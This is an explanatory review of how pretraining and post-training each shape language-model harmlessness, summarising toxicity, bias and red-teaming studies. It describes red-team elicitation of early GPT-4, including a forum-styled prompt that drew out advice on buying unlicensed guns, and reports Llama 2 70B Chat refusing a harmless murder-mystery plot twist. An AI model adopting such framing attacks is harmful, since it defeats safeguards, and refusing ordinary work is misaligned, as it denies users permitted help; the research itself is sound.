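# What pretraining and RLHF each contribute to a language model's harmlessness

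## Pretraining, RLHF and what counts as harmless

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers build them in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text. Post-training is much shorter and turns the model into an assistant. The best-known method of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of the model's answers. The finished assistant will usually decline to explain how to build a bomb and will seldom insult the user. It matters in practice how much of this harmlessness comes from each phase, because that affects where a developer should spend effort and what remains when someone undoes the post-training.

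### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model receives a passage, such as "the kettle began to", and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters so that the token the author wrote next, perhaps "boil", gets a higher probability next time. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the passage and runs the model again.

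Pretraining treats a question like any other text. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says that GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, could produce untruthful or toxic output partly because it was trained to predict the next word of internet text rather than to safely do what a user wants. In OpenAI's example, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It produced a list of further requests, beginning with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human feedback, started to tell the story of the landing.

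GPT-3 was continuing the text, as it was trained to do. On a web page, a line like that one might well appear in a list of similar lines, such as a teacher's worksheet, so more of the list is a likely continuation. An assistant answers because its developers have trained it on text where an answer follows the request.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses nearly all of the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents in unusual detail the pipeline for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining follows, on a smaller and more carefully selected set of texts. For Olmo 3, this set contained 100 billion tokens, with an emphasis on code, mathematics and question answering. The result is the base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning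 (SFT), developers train the base model to imitate example answers.

After SFT, developers train the assistant on comparisons between answers. In RLHF, people compare several answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a second model (the reward model) to those choices so that it can score any answer. Reinforcement learning then shifts the assistant towards answers with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

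*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT by applying SFT and then RLHF to GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked outputs. The datasets were small, with roughly 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. OpenAI said the whole procedure used under 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and for that reason described it as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had. That claim is about capability, and the size of the datasets doesn't show whether harmlessness was also already present in the base model.

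The line between the two phases has also become harder to draw. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that midtraining has no widely agreed definition and traces the term, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies the term to any intermediate phase and lists instruction-formatted text among the common ingredients. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and worked reasoning in Olmo 3's midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. A base model from 2025 may therefore have seen many requests paired with answers, so it is no longer safe to assume that it was trained only on raw web text. Because midtraining comes before any training as an assistant, any harmlessness it supplies counts as the base model's.

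Post-training has since expanded to include more methods. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) list AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human judge, alongside human feedback and DPO. They also cite training that teaches a model to reason over written safety specifications. Much reinforcement learning now uses tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer and no reward model of human preferences is needed. Preference comparisons can also be made without people. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the preferred answers came from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller one. Developers also order the steps differently. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 went through DPO and then reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5, another open model, went through reinforcement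 learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage.

People often use "RLHF" loosely to mean all of post-training. A claim that RLHF made a recent model behave well may therefore refer to several methods, some of which use no human feedback.

A system prompt can also change a model's answers a good deal, without any training. It is a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation, and it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

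### Four kinds of harm

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, proposed that an AI is aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues adopted these three criteria and specified that a harmless model should not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment.

Harmlessness in that sense is a reasonable aim but hard to measure. OpenAI's contractors at first had to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the label because it required too much speculation about how the text would later be used. For example, a toxic sentence does damage in a customer chatbot but may be useful to someone building a toxicity detector. The team instead asked narrower questions, such as whether an answer denigrates a protected class or contains violent content. Most later work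 has also used narrower questions, and a published figure for harmlessness is a rate on a particular set of prompts. It helps to distinguish four kinds of harm.

The first is toxic language, such as insults, slurs and threats. In a common test, RealToxicityPrompts, the model continues the opening of a sentence, and a classifier scores the continuation for toxicity.

Social bias is a different failure, because a model can express a stereotype in polite language. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested for this bias by giving models 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 demographic groups and counting how often each model agreed.

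Another kind of harm is helping with dangerous requests. Askell and colleagues give the example of building a bomb, where the assistant should politely refuse and ideally also recognise a disguised version of the request. Such requests bring harmlessness into conflict with helpfulness. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness during training, but in the final evaluation they asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers, for instance by asking for help planning a bank robbery. They succeeded far more easily against models whose RLHF had rewarded only helpfulness than against models whose RLHF had rewarded both helpfulness and harmlessness. RLHF pushes a model towards whatever the raters prefer, so it improves harmlessness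 only if they prefer harmless answers.

The last kind is hostile or manipulative conduct towards the user, such as threatening them or exploiting their feelings over the course of a conversation. Microsoft's Sydney chatbot of February 2023 is the famous example. The checklist that Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors has no item for this conduct; the closest is whether an answer is inappropriate for a customer assistant. A test that scores one continuation at a time can easily miss it too, because the pressure may build over many turns.

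A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it might refuse every question about explosives but still agree with a claim that some nationality is lazy.

### What a fair comparison needs

Base alignment is how harmless a base model's output is under a stated prompt, before any post-training. Added alignment is the change in harmlessness that post-training produces in that model. Both depend on the test as well as the model.

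Olmo 3's developers released the model as it stood after each training stage, so researchers can measure how each stage affects harmlessness. Latif and colleagues gave the harmful requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench to the 7-billion-parameter base model and the later versions trained from it, and had another AI model judge whether each answer gave real assistance. The base model's answers were unsafe 39.0% of the time and the finished conversational model's 3.9%, so post-training reduced the rate by about 35 percentage points on this test. After SFT alone, the rate was 3.0%. DPO then raised it, and reinforcement learning reversed only part of that increase. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% after SFT and ended at 9.8%.

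Ettinger and colleagues found the same pattern in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 using their own safety score, where higher is better: 92.1 after SFT, 88.9 after DPO and 89.5 in the finished model. Anyone who compared only the base and finished models would have credited the later stages with a safety gain that came from SFT. Those later stages aimed largely at ability, conversation and brevity, so the results do not show that RLHF on harmlessness comparisons would be useless.

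Latif and colleagues also tested variants in which reinforcement learning started directly from the base model, with no SFT. These variants' unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% after training on instruction-following tasks to 55.7% after training on a general set, well above the base model's rate.

The 39.0% probably makes the base model look more aligned than it is, because some of its responses to the other 61% of requests were likely failures to answer rather than refusals. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports near-zero refusal across the base models it covers, whereas their instruction-tuned counterparts refuse reliably. A base model that responds to a request for a weapon with a list of further requests, much as GPT-3 did with the moon landing, gives no real assistance and so counts as safe.

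Researchers need to measure the effect of SFT separately, both for harms that increase and for harms that decrease. Li and colleagues measured four small models before post-training, after SFT, and again after either DPO or PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT. For each model, DPO and PPO both started from the same SFT version. Scores for agreement with stereotypes rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8 on a 0-to-1 scale, mostly during SFT. Someone comparing only the original and final models would have attributed the rise to preference training.

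The comparison must also use the base model that the SFT model was trained from. *Coopshift* (2026) describes how InternLM2's developers released two models that could pass for the base. The SFT model was trained from the one without additional pretraining, so a researcher who picked the other would count a difference in pretraining as an effect of SFT. For some models, outside researchers cannot make the comparison at all. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open model, has no released base version.

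The remaining condition is the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that requests written for InstructGPT would put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they also tested on requests that customers had written for GPT-3. They also tested GPT-3 with a prefix, a few examples meant to get it to follow instructions, after two of them had each spent an hour looking for the best one. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the prefix 71% of the time. These ratings are of overall quality and are weak evidence about harm, but they show that some of the apparent gap between a base model and an assistant comes from how the base model is prompted. System prompts can affect comparisons in the same way, so they have to match across the models under test.

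A comparison of two commercial chatbots meets none of these conditions. The chatbots generally differ in pretraining text, size, SFT examples, preference data and system prompt, and perhaps in filters outside the model. If one is ruder, any of these differences might be the cause.

Comparisons across model sizes have a related weakness. The most quoted result about InstructGPT is that raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On those prompts, post-training outweighed a hundredfold difference in size. But because size and training both changed, we can't use this result to determine what RLHF added to the small model or what pretraining had given the large one. That requires comparisons at a fixed size, which Ouyang and colleagues also made.

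*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reverses this design by holding SFT and DPO identical and varying only the last stretch of pretraining, so any difference between the finished models must come from that stretch. The model with safety-related pretraining was slightly less capable than its counterpart.

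## What a pretrained model produces without alignment training

Pretraining trains a model to predict text accurately, whatever its content. The web contains insults, stereotypes and instructions for committing crimes, so a model that predicts the web well can produce all of these. A base model has no single level of harmlessness, because what it produces depends heavily on the prompt. The same model may continue a recipe politely but continue a racist rant with more abuse.

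### Why accurate prediction reproduces harm

For each token in the training text, the model's penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave that token. The penalty is calculated the same way for slurs as for any other token. If a slur comes next 30% of the time in passages of a certain kind, the average penalty on those passages is lowest when the model gives the slur a probability of exactly 30%. A lower probability would make the output more polite but increase the average penalty, and nothing in the objective rewards politeness.

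To get such probabilities right, the model has to use the preceding text as evidence of what kind of passage it is in. An insult is much more likely halfway through a forum quarrel than in a chemistry textbook, and spelling, tone, layout and subject help to distinguish the two. When someone later generates text from the model, the prompt supplies this evidence. If the prompt reads like the start of a quarrel, the model is likely to continue the quarrel.

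The harmful share of the corpus doesn't have to be large. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan et al., 2020) examined the roughly 8 million web documents on which OpenAI had trained GPT-2. A classifier rated 4.3% of them toxic, even though OpenAI had used a blocklist to exclude offensive Reddit communities. Reddit users had shared at least 63,000 of the documents in communities that the site banned or restricted.

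Stereotypes can come from documents that contain no abuse. If news reports mention a religious group mainly in connection with attacks, a model trained on them becomes more likely to produce words about attacks after the group's name, even if every report is accurate. Knowledge that is useful for crime can also come from respectable sources, such as toxicology textbooks. A model may even piece such knowledge together from passages that don't state it directly. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, trained small models on invented medical facts and found that attacks on the models could still draw out harmful answers after every passage that directly gave such an answer had been removed.

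To test how the training corpus affects output, Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 web documents, using toxic documents for one copy of the model and non-toxic documents for another. When generating 25 passages without a prompt, the original GPT-2 had a 33% chance of producing at least one toxic passage. The chance fell to 9% after training on the non-toxic documents and rose to 93% after training on the toxic ones. All three models shared the same earlier training, so the extra documents must account for the difference.

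Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, mention an extreme case. In June 2022 an independent researcher trained a model called GPT-4chan on harmful posts from a message board known for racism and sexism, and later deployed it. (The name comes from the site, 4chan, and has nothing to do with OpenAI's GPT-4.)

### Toxic continuations of harmless sentences

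To build the RealToxicityPrompts test, Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages and used the first half of each as a prompt, averaging about 12 tokens. They scored the text with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates how likely a comment is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. They counted anything scoring 0.5 or more as toxic, which made about 22,000 prompts toxic and 77,000 non-toxic. Each model then generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt.

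GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the harmless ones. The other models did so for 44% to 60% of the harmless prompts.

These percentages depend on the number of continuations generated for each prompt. If each continuation had the same probability *p* of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would be 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵, which reaches 50% when *p* is about 2.7%. Some prompts draw toxic text far more often than others, so the average rate per continuation must be higher than 2.7%, but the chance that a single continuation was toxic was still much lower than these percentages.

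A few per cent of toxic output is a lot for a product that generates text for millions of people. *GLaM* (2021), Google's paper on a large language model, warns that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for an application. Models also produced toxic text without a prompt, given enough attempts. In Gehman and colleagues' tests, every model was expected to produce a passage that scored above the 0.5 toxicity threshold within 100 passages, and most were expected to produce one above 0.9 within 1,000.

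However, at least a third of the harmless prompts were the openings of sentences that later turned toxic. Toxic sentences are fairly rare online, so the researchers deliberately collected more of them. Half of the 100,000 full sentences scored above 0.5, but only about 22,000 of the prompts did. Some of the prompts that led every model to produce toxic text ended with an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of", after which an insult is a fairly natural continuation. The 50% figure would presumably be lower for prompts taken from a random sample of web sentences.

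Gehman and colleagues warn that toxicity classifiers such as Perspective overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities or is written in African American English. The researchers also rated 100 GPT-2 passages themselves, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with Perspective's scores, compared with 0.83 for human-written documents.

One model in the study, CTRL, accepts a label for the kind of text it should generate. Gehman and colleagues ran it with a label for general web text and again with a label for Wikipedia. Without any other prompt, the Wikipedia label led to clearly less toxic output. Most of that advantage disappeared when the model was also given half a sentence from the test. With the Wikipedia label, 44% of harmless prompts led to toxic text at least once, compared with 50% with the web label. The half sentence apparently affected toxicity more than the label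 did. *GLaM* likewise reports that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed the toxicity of the prompts.

Larger base models were no less toxic on this test. The version of GPT-2 in the main comparison scored 48% on harmless prompts and 88% on toxic ones, almost the same as GPT-3, which had over a thousand times as many parameters. GPT-1 was about as small as that version of GPT-2 and did worse than both models. Gehman and colleagues suggest this was because its training text, a collection of books, was unusually toxic.

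OpenAI had designed GPT-3's corpus to resemble GPT-2's, so the results fit the idea that the corpus matters more than size. They don't establish a general rule, because there are few of them and the models also differed in other ways. But there is no obvious reason why size alone should help, since a larger model is better at predicting text, including abusive text.

### Violence in GPT-3's completions about Muslims

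In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) gave GPT-3 the prompt "Two Muslims walked into a", which sounds like the start of a joke. Of 100 completions, 66 contained violent language. When the prompt named Christians instead, the share was around 13 to 15%. The weapons and settings varied between completions, so GPT-3 was not simply repeating a few memorised headlines.

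Abid and colleagues also had GPT-3 complete the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to". It produced "terrorist" or a related word 23% of the time. It didn't link any of the other five religious groups in the test to a single stereotype that often; "Jewish" led to "money" 5% of the time.

The measure of violence was crude. A completion counted as violent if it contained any of a list of keywords, in whole or in part, and the list includes "shot" and "ax". Taken literally, this rule would count any completion containing the word "tax", as well as one of the paper's own samples, in which the two men order two shots of vodka. It would also count stories in which the Muslims are the victims. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) addressed this last problem by separating out cases where the character in the prompt did not commit the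 violence. Abid and colleagues used the same kind of count for every religion, so loose matching is unlikely to explain a gap of about 50 percentage points, but the 66% is only an approximate measure of how many completions were violent.

Some changes to the prompt made violent completions much less common, but others did not have the expected effect. When the researchers wrote that the two Muslims had walked into a mosque to worship peacefully, the completions were still consistently violent. When they put "Muslims are hard-working" before the original prompt, only about 20% were violent. They tried 50 positive adjectives in this added sentence, which reduced the violent share from 66% to 46% on average. The best six reduced it to 20%.

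Surprisingly, "calm" made no significant difference, while "luxurious" worked well at reducing violent completions. After "luxurious", many of the completions were about money or expensive meals. The adjective seems to have worked by changing the subject to one where violence is less common. It didn't change the model's parameters, so the violent completions would return without it.

These results are from GPT-3 before any training on human feedback. *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) reports that two attempts to replicate the finding on InstructGPT produced few violent completions and only a weak bias.

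### What testers found in early GPT-4

A more capable model can write offensive sentences, and it may also know enough to help someone commit a crime. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, a document about a model's risks and the measures taken against them. The card describes an early version of GPT-4 with minimal safeguards. From August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields including chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear risk, to look for harmful behaviour in this version and others.

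The early version of GPT-4 could produce encouragement to self-harm, hateful and harassing messages, material useful for planning attacks, and instructions for finding illegal content. One tester asked how to express hatred of Jews without having the post removed from Twitter, and the model suggested euphemisms. It also wrote jokes mocking a Muslim man in a wheelchair and outlined a program that would rate people's attractiveness by race and gender. In another test, some versions of GPT-4 hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote.

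In one published example, a tester prompted early GPT-4 much as someone would prompt a base model. The prompt looked like a page from a gun-rights forum, with a question about where to buy unlicensed guns and the first words of an answer. The model continued the answer.

However, OpenAI had already fine-tuned early GPT-4 to follow instructions, so it was not a pure base model. The company says it didn't use the base model for this comparison because the experts struggled to bring out the behaviour they were looking for. The base model may have continued the text of their requests instead of answering, as GPT-3 did with the moon landing.

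The findings therefore reflect both what GPT-4 had learned in pretraining and its later training to answer questions. The knowledge probably came from pretraining. OpenAI found that the base model and the finished model did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, and concluded that GPT-4's exam abilities came mainly from pretraining. It is harder to say how readily the base model would have given the same harmful information. It might have done so if a user wrote a suitable opening for it to continue, but produced something useless if the user simply asked.

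OpenAI also chose the examples to illustrate particular risks, so they don't show how often early GPT-4 behaved this way. OpenAI had already reduced the amount of some unwanted material in the training text, such as inappropriate erotic content, so the model was not trained on raw web text.

### Open base models in 2025 and 2026

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) reports that two open base models from Meta, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, had compliance rates of 75% and 88% on harmful requests. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, was 38%. These figures are rough because the test had only 20 prompts. Since 88% of 20 is 17.6, the scoring must have involved more than one yes-or-no verdict per prompt. Both Llama rates are around twice the 39.0% that Latif and colleagues found for the Olmo 3 base model on a different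 set of requests.

Direct requests are an awkward test for a model that continues text, so *Safety Pretraining* (2025) introduced a test of how often base models complete unsafe prompts in a harmful way. A standard base model did so 44% of the time. Li, Tang and colleagues ran the same test on a 1.7-billion-parameter base model, which gave harmful completions only 9.89% of the time. They had pretrained it on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text already filtered for quality and safety. The corpus probably explains a good part of this difference, although the two teams may have judged the completions differently.

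Even after instruction tuning, a model's likelihood of producing toxic language depends heavily on the prompt. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B had a 2.58% probability of toxic output after harmless prompts and 62.79% after toxic ones. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the figures were 4.67% and 79.26%. The instruction-tuned models were consistently less toxic than their base versions.

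A base model can produce harmful output at a high rate without favouring harm. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) tested for a preference with prompts in which a user is about to ask for one of two tasks, one harmless and one harmful. A coin flip decides which, and the text stops just before the user gives the result. A model that leans towards one task would assign a higher probability to the result that selects it, "heads" or "tails". Nguyen paired 10 harmless tasks with 10 harmful ones and presented each pair in four ways, so that a general preference for "heads" or for the first task would cancel out.

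Across 13 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the average difference between the two probabilities stayed near zero. Only the largest, Qwen 2.5 72B, leaned mildly towards the harmless task. Most of the post-trained versions leaned clearly that way. The test covers only what the model predicts a user will say, so a base model could still lean one way when predicting an assistant's answer.

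Base models refuse some harmful requests, as *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) notes, but the rates vary widely. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, Peng, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested base models with 200 plainly worded harmful requests and recorded refusal rates of 97.5% for a Qwen model, 47.5% for a Llama model and 29.5% for a Ministral model. These results are hard to reconcile with the near-zero refusal that *How I Aligned Your Model* reports for base models. Differences in how the researchers presented the requests may partly explain the discrepancy.

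## How much harmlessness a prompt can draw from a base model

Prompting does not change a model's parameters, so if a prompted base model refuses a request for a bomb recipe, it must have learned in pretraining what such a request looks like and how people refuse it. This makes prompting a fairly direct test of what pretraining supplies. But the prompt also adds information. If it includes an instruction to refuse dangerous requests, the model only has to apply that rule, so a prompt that never mentions refusal is a stricter test.

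### The helpful, honest, harmless prompt

Askell and colleagues ran a test of the stricter kind at Anthropic in 2021, on base models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Two of the researchers wrote 14 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, about 4,600 words long, and placed them before each new request as the "HHH prompt", for helpful, honest and harmless. The assistant in these conversations is always polite, helpful and accurate, but it never has to refuse a dangerous request.

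To test the models, the researchers wrote about 200 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. About 50 of them concerned harmlessness. For each question *q* and answer *a*, the researchers computed log [*P*(*a*|*q*) / *P*(*a*)], which measures how much more likely the answer becomes when it follows the question. Dividing by *P*(*a*) keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because they are long. A model got a question right if the better answer had the higher score. The prompt improved accuracy, and more so for larger models. This held for the harmlessness questions too, although the prompt contained no example of a refusal.

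So the larger models had apparently learned in pretraining that a polite, accurate assistant also won't help with a crime. Askell and colleagues also noticed that the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour in conversation. However, preferring a good answer that someone else has written is easier than producing one for a user who is trying to get a bad one. Ganguli and colleagues later found that the prompt didn't make it much harder for hostile testers to get harmful answers from models.

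The team also measured the toxicity of the text the models wrote after 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Without the HHH prompt, average toxicity rose steadily with model size. These models shared the same training data, so this is better evidence about the effect of size than the comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-3. The HHH prompt reduced toxicity after non-toxic openings. After toxic openings, the reduction grew with model size and became clear only at around 12 billion parameters.

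The prompted models received more than the 14 conversations. The researchers also wrapped each opening in a request for a "non-toxic" completion and began the assistant's reply by announcing a harmless one, while the plain base models received only the opening. Some of the reduction in toxicity may therefore come from asking for clean text. The measurement also depended on where the completion ended. Letting the prompted models go on to write the user's next line, typically a cheerful thank-you, lowered the average toxicity after toxic openings by more than the prompt itself had, so the researchers blocked such lines.

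Contractors who chatted with the models slightly preferred those given the full prompt to those given a version with a single conversation. They were judging helpfulness and honesty, and they didn't test a model without a prompt because it would have been unlikely to keep to the dialogue format.

### Context distillation

A prompt of 4,600 words takes up room in the model's input and costs computation with every request. Askell and colleagues avoided this by training a copy of the model to behave as if the prompt were there, a technique they called context distillation. The copy learns by minimising

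*L*(θ) = *D*ₖₗ( *p*₀(*X* | *C*) ‖ *p*_θ(*X*) )

Here *C* is the prompt, *X* is a piece of ordinary text, *p*₀ is the original model and *p*_θ is the copy. The KL divergence *D*ₖₗ measures how far the copy's probabilities are from the original's, and is zero when they match. Both models receive the text, but only the original receives the prompt before it.

Context distillation differs from training on the prompt itself. Suppose the prompt is the list of numbers from 1 to 63. A model given this list as context predicts 64 next, while a model trained on the list learns to predict lists that start at 1. A context-distilled model behaves like the first, as if the 14 conversations had just taken place.

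The team ran the 52-billion-parameter model with the prompt over a mixture of pretraining text and Stack Exchange questions, and recorded its 50 most likely tokens at each position. They then trained models of every size to match these predictions. The distilled models were about as non-toxic as the prompted ones, though contractors preferred the prompted ones about 53% of the time.

For the largest model, the training target was simply its own prompted behaviour. The procedure altered its parameters and made it less toxic without any human ratings or any examples of refusal. A change in the parameters is thus not enough to show that post-training taught the model something about harm that it didn't know. (The smaller models are a different case, since they were learning from a larger one.)

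### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this suspicion into a general claim, which they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which of the many formats it has learned it should use with users. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough for post-training.

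In "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment", researchers fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 example questions and answers, without reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 and took the remaining 50 from an existing dataset. They varied the questions but kept the answers in the consistent style of a helpful assistant.

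Crowd workers compared the general quality of answers from the finished model, LIMA, with those from other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time.

The safety result was weaker. Of the 1,000 examples, 13 paired a toxic or malicious request with an answer that declined some or all of it and explained why. Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA on 30 sensitive prompts. It answered 80% of them safely, but only six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused outright to give a celebrity's address but was more likely to respond unsafely when the bad intent was implicit. The test was very small, and it did not include a version of the model trained without the 13 refusals, so it is unclear whether those examples taught LIMA to refuse or whether any polite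 examples would have had the same effect.

Evidence from outside safety also counts against the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared training on LIMA's 1,000 general examples with training on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either school mathematics or questions that need several steps of lookup. The task-specific examples gave much better results on those tasks. If post-training only had to teach a chat style, the gap should have been smaller.

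### Which words post-training changes

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the hypothesis token by token. They had a chat model, such as the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, answer a question by always choosing the most likely next token. At each position, they gave the question and the answer so far to the corresponding base model and checked where it ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

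Over 1,000 instructions, the chat model's choice of token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Hello", "Thank" and "However", and rarely affected the facts in an answer. Lin and colleagues found that the gap between the models was widest at the start, and that by about the fifth token the chat model's choice had an average rank better than fifth in the base model.

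This supports the superficial view of what a chat model knows, but it supports that view of harmlessness much less, because "sorry", "cannot" and the start of "apologise" are among the tokens that shifted most often. One such word can determine whether a model refuses a request for a weapon. A base model that would have begun with "Sure" may still agree with nearly every later token of the chat model's refusal, because once it is given "I'm sorry, but I can't" it will naturally continue refusing. Since the method always gives the base model the chat model's preceding tokens, it can't show how often the base model would have chosen them itself. Also, only 200 of the 1,000 instructions were harmful.

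### URIAL

Lin and colleagues therefore also let base models write whole answers, using a prompt they named URIAL. It contains a system prompt and three questions with example answers, about 1,000 tokens in all. In one example, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer expresses sympathy, refuses the request and suggests going to the authorities. The system prompt also forbids harmful, unethical or illegal content, even where it would be useful. URIAL is a more lenient test than the HHH prompt because it both states the rule and demonstrates it.

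GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary instructions for helpfulness, and ChatGPT scored the answers to the 200 harmful instructions for safety. Both used a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Set-up | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base | question only | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Llama 2 7B base | three plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 |
| Llama 2 7B base | three examples looked up for each question | 3.98 | 2.17 |
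| Llama 2 7B base | URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | SFT and RLHF | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| Llama 2 70B base | question only | 3.70 | 1.50 |
| Llama 2 70B base | URIAL | 4.72 | 4.96 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | SFT and RLHF | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B base | URIAL | 4.57 | 4.92 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | SFT | 4.36 | 4.75 |

Looking up relevant examples for each question made the small Llama 2 base model nearly as helpful as the chat version, but its safety score stayed close to 2. Showing a base model how to answer questions evidently doesn't stop it from answering harmful ones. Safety rose steeply only with URIAL, whose prompt includes an instruction to answer safely. URIAL's example of a refusal may not have been essential, because the 70B model still scored 4.88 on safety with only the system prompt and a single example about renewable energy.

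With URIAL, the large Llama 2 and Mistral models came close to or exceeded the safety of their trained counterparts, but the small Llama 2 model did not. If every answer had scored either 1 or 5, a mean safety score of 4.29 would correspond to about 18% unsafe answers. Using eight examples, including an additional one on safety, raised the safety score to 4.97 but lowered most of the other scores.

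These scores come from plain requests, each made once, with no attempt to argue the model out of its instructions. The trained models also had the system prompts their developers recommended, so their scores don't isolate the effect of training. Llama 2 70B Chat got a perfect score, but it was so cautious that it refused to suggest a plot twist for a murder mystery. Lin and colleagues don't propose URIAL as a general replacement for post-training, which they think may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

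### Recovering a chat model's answers

A base model prompted to match a chat model's score may still give different answers. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) tried to reproduce the chat model's answers, using 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models and 484 open-ended questions such as "Why can parrots talk?"

They first asked whether post-training had suppressed useful answers, since samples from a chat model are more alike than samples from its base model. The base-model content missing from the chat model's answers was mostly unhelpful, and a single long chat answer tended to combine points that the base model had spread over several answers. On controversial yes-or-no questions, the base model usually took one side and the chat model usually presented both.

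Lake and colleagues then searched for prompts that would make the base model imitate the chat model. They measured the overlap between two answers as the number of word stems the answers shared, divided by the number of different stems across the two. On one set of questions, the closest of five base-model answers under the best prompts overlapped with Llama 2 Chat's answer by 0.33, while two Llama 2 Chat answers to the same question overlapped by 0.34 on average. On the other set, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. They concluded that post-training captures the useful part of a base model's behaviour but does not extend it.

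The best prompts, however, included a summary of the chat model's answer to the same question. The experiment therefore shows that the base model can write such an answer when told roughly what to include, but not that it can choose that content unaided. With URIAL alone, the Llama 2 base model scored 4.00 for helpfulness on the controversial questions, while the chat model scored 4.78. Lin and colleagues had found a smaller gap, in the base model's favor.

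The study didn't score safety, and its conclusion would apply only weakly to refusals. A base model can write a refusal, since the web contains plenty of them, but an assistant's harmlessness depends on how reliably it refuses when it should. Keeping the best of five samples is a poor way to measure that reliability.

### Refusals without instructions

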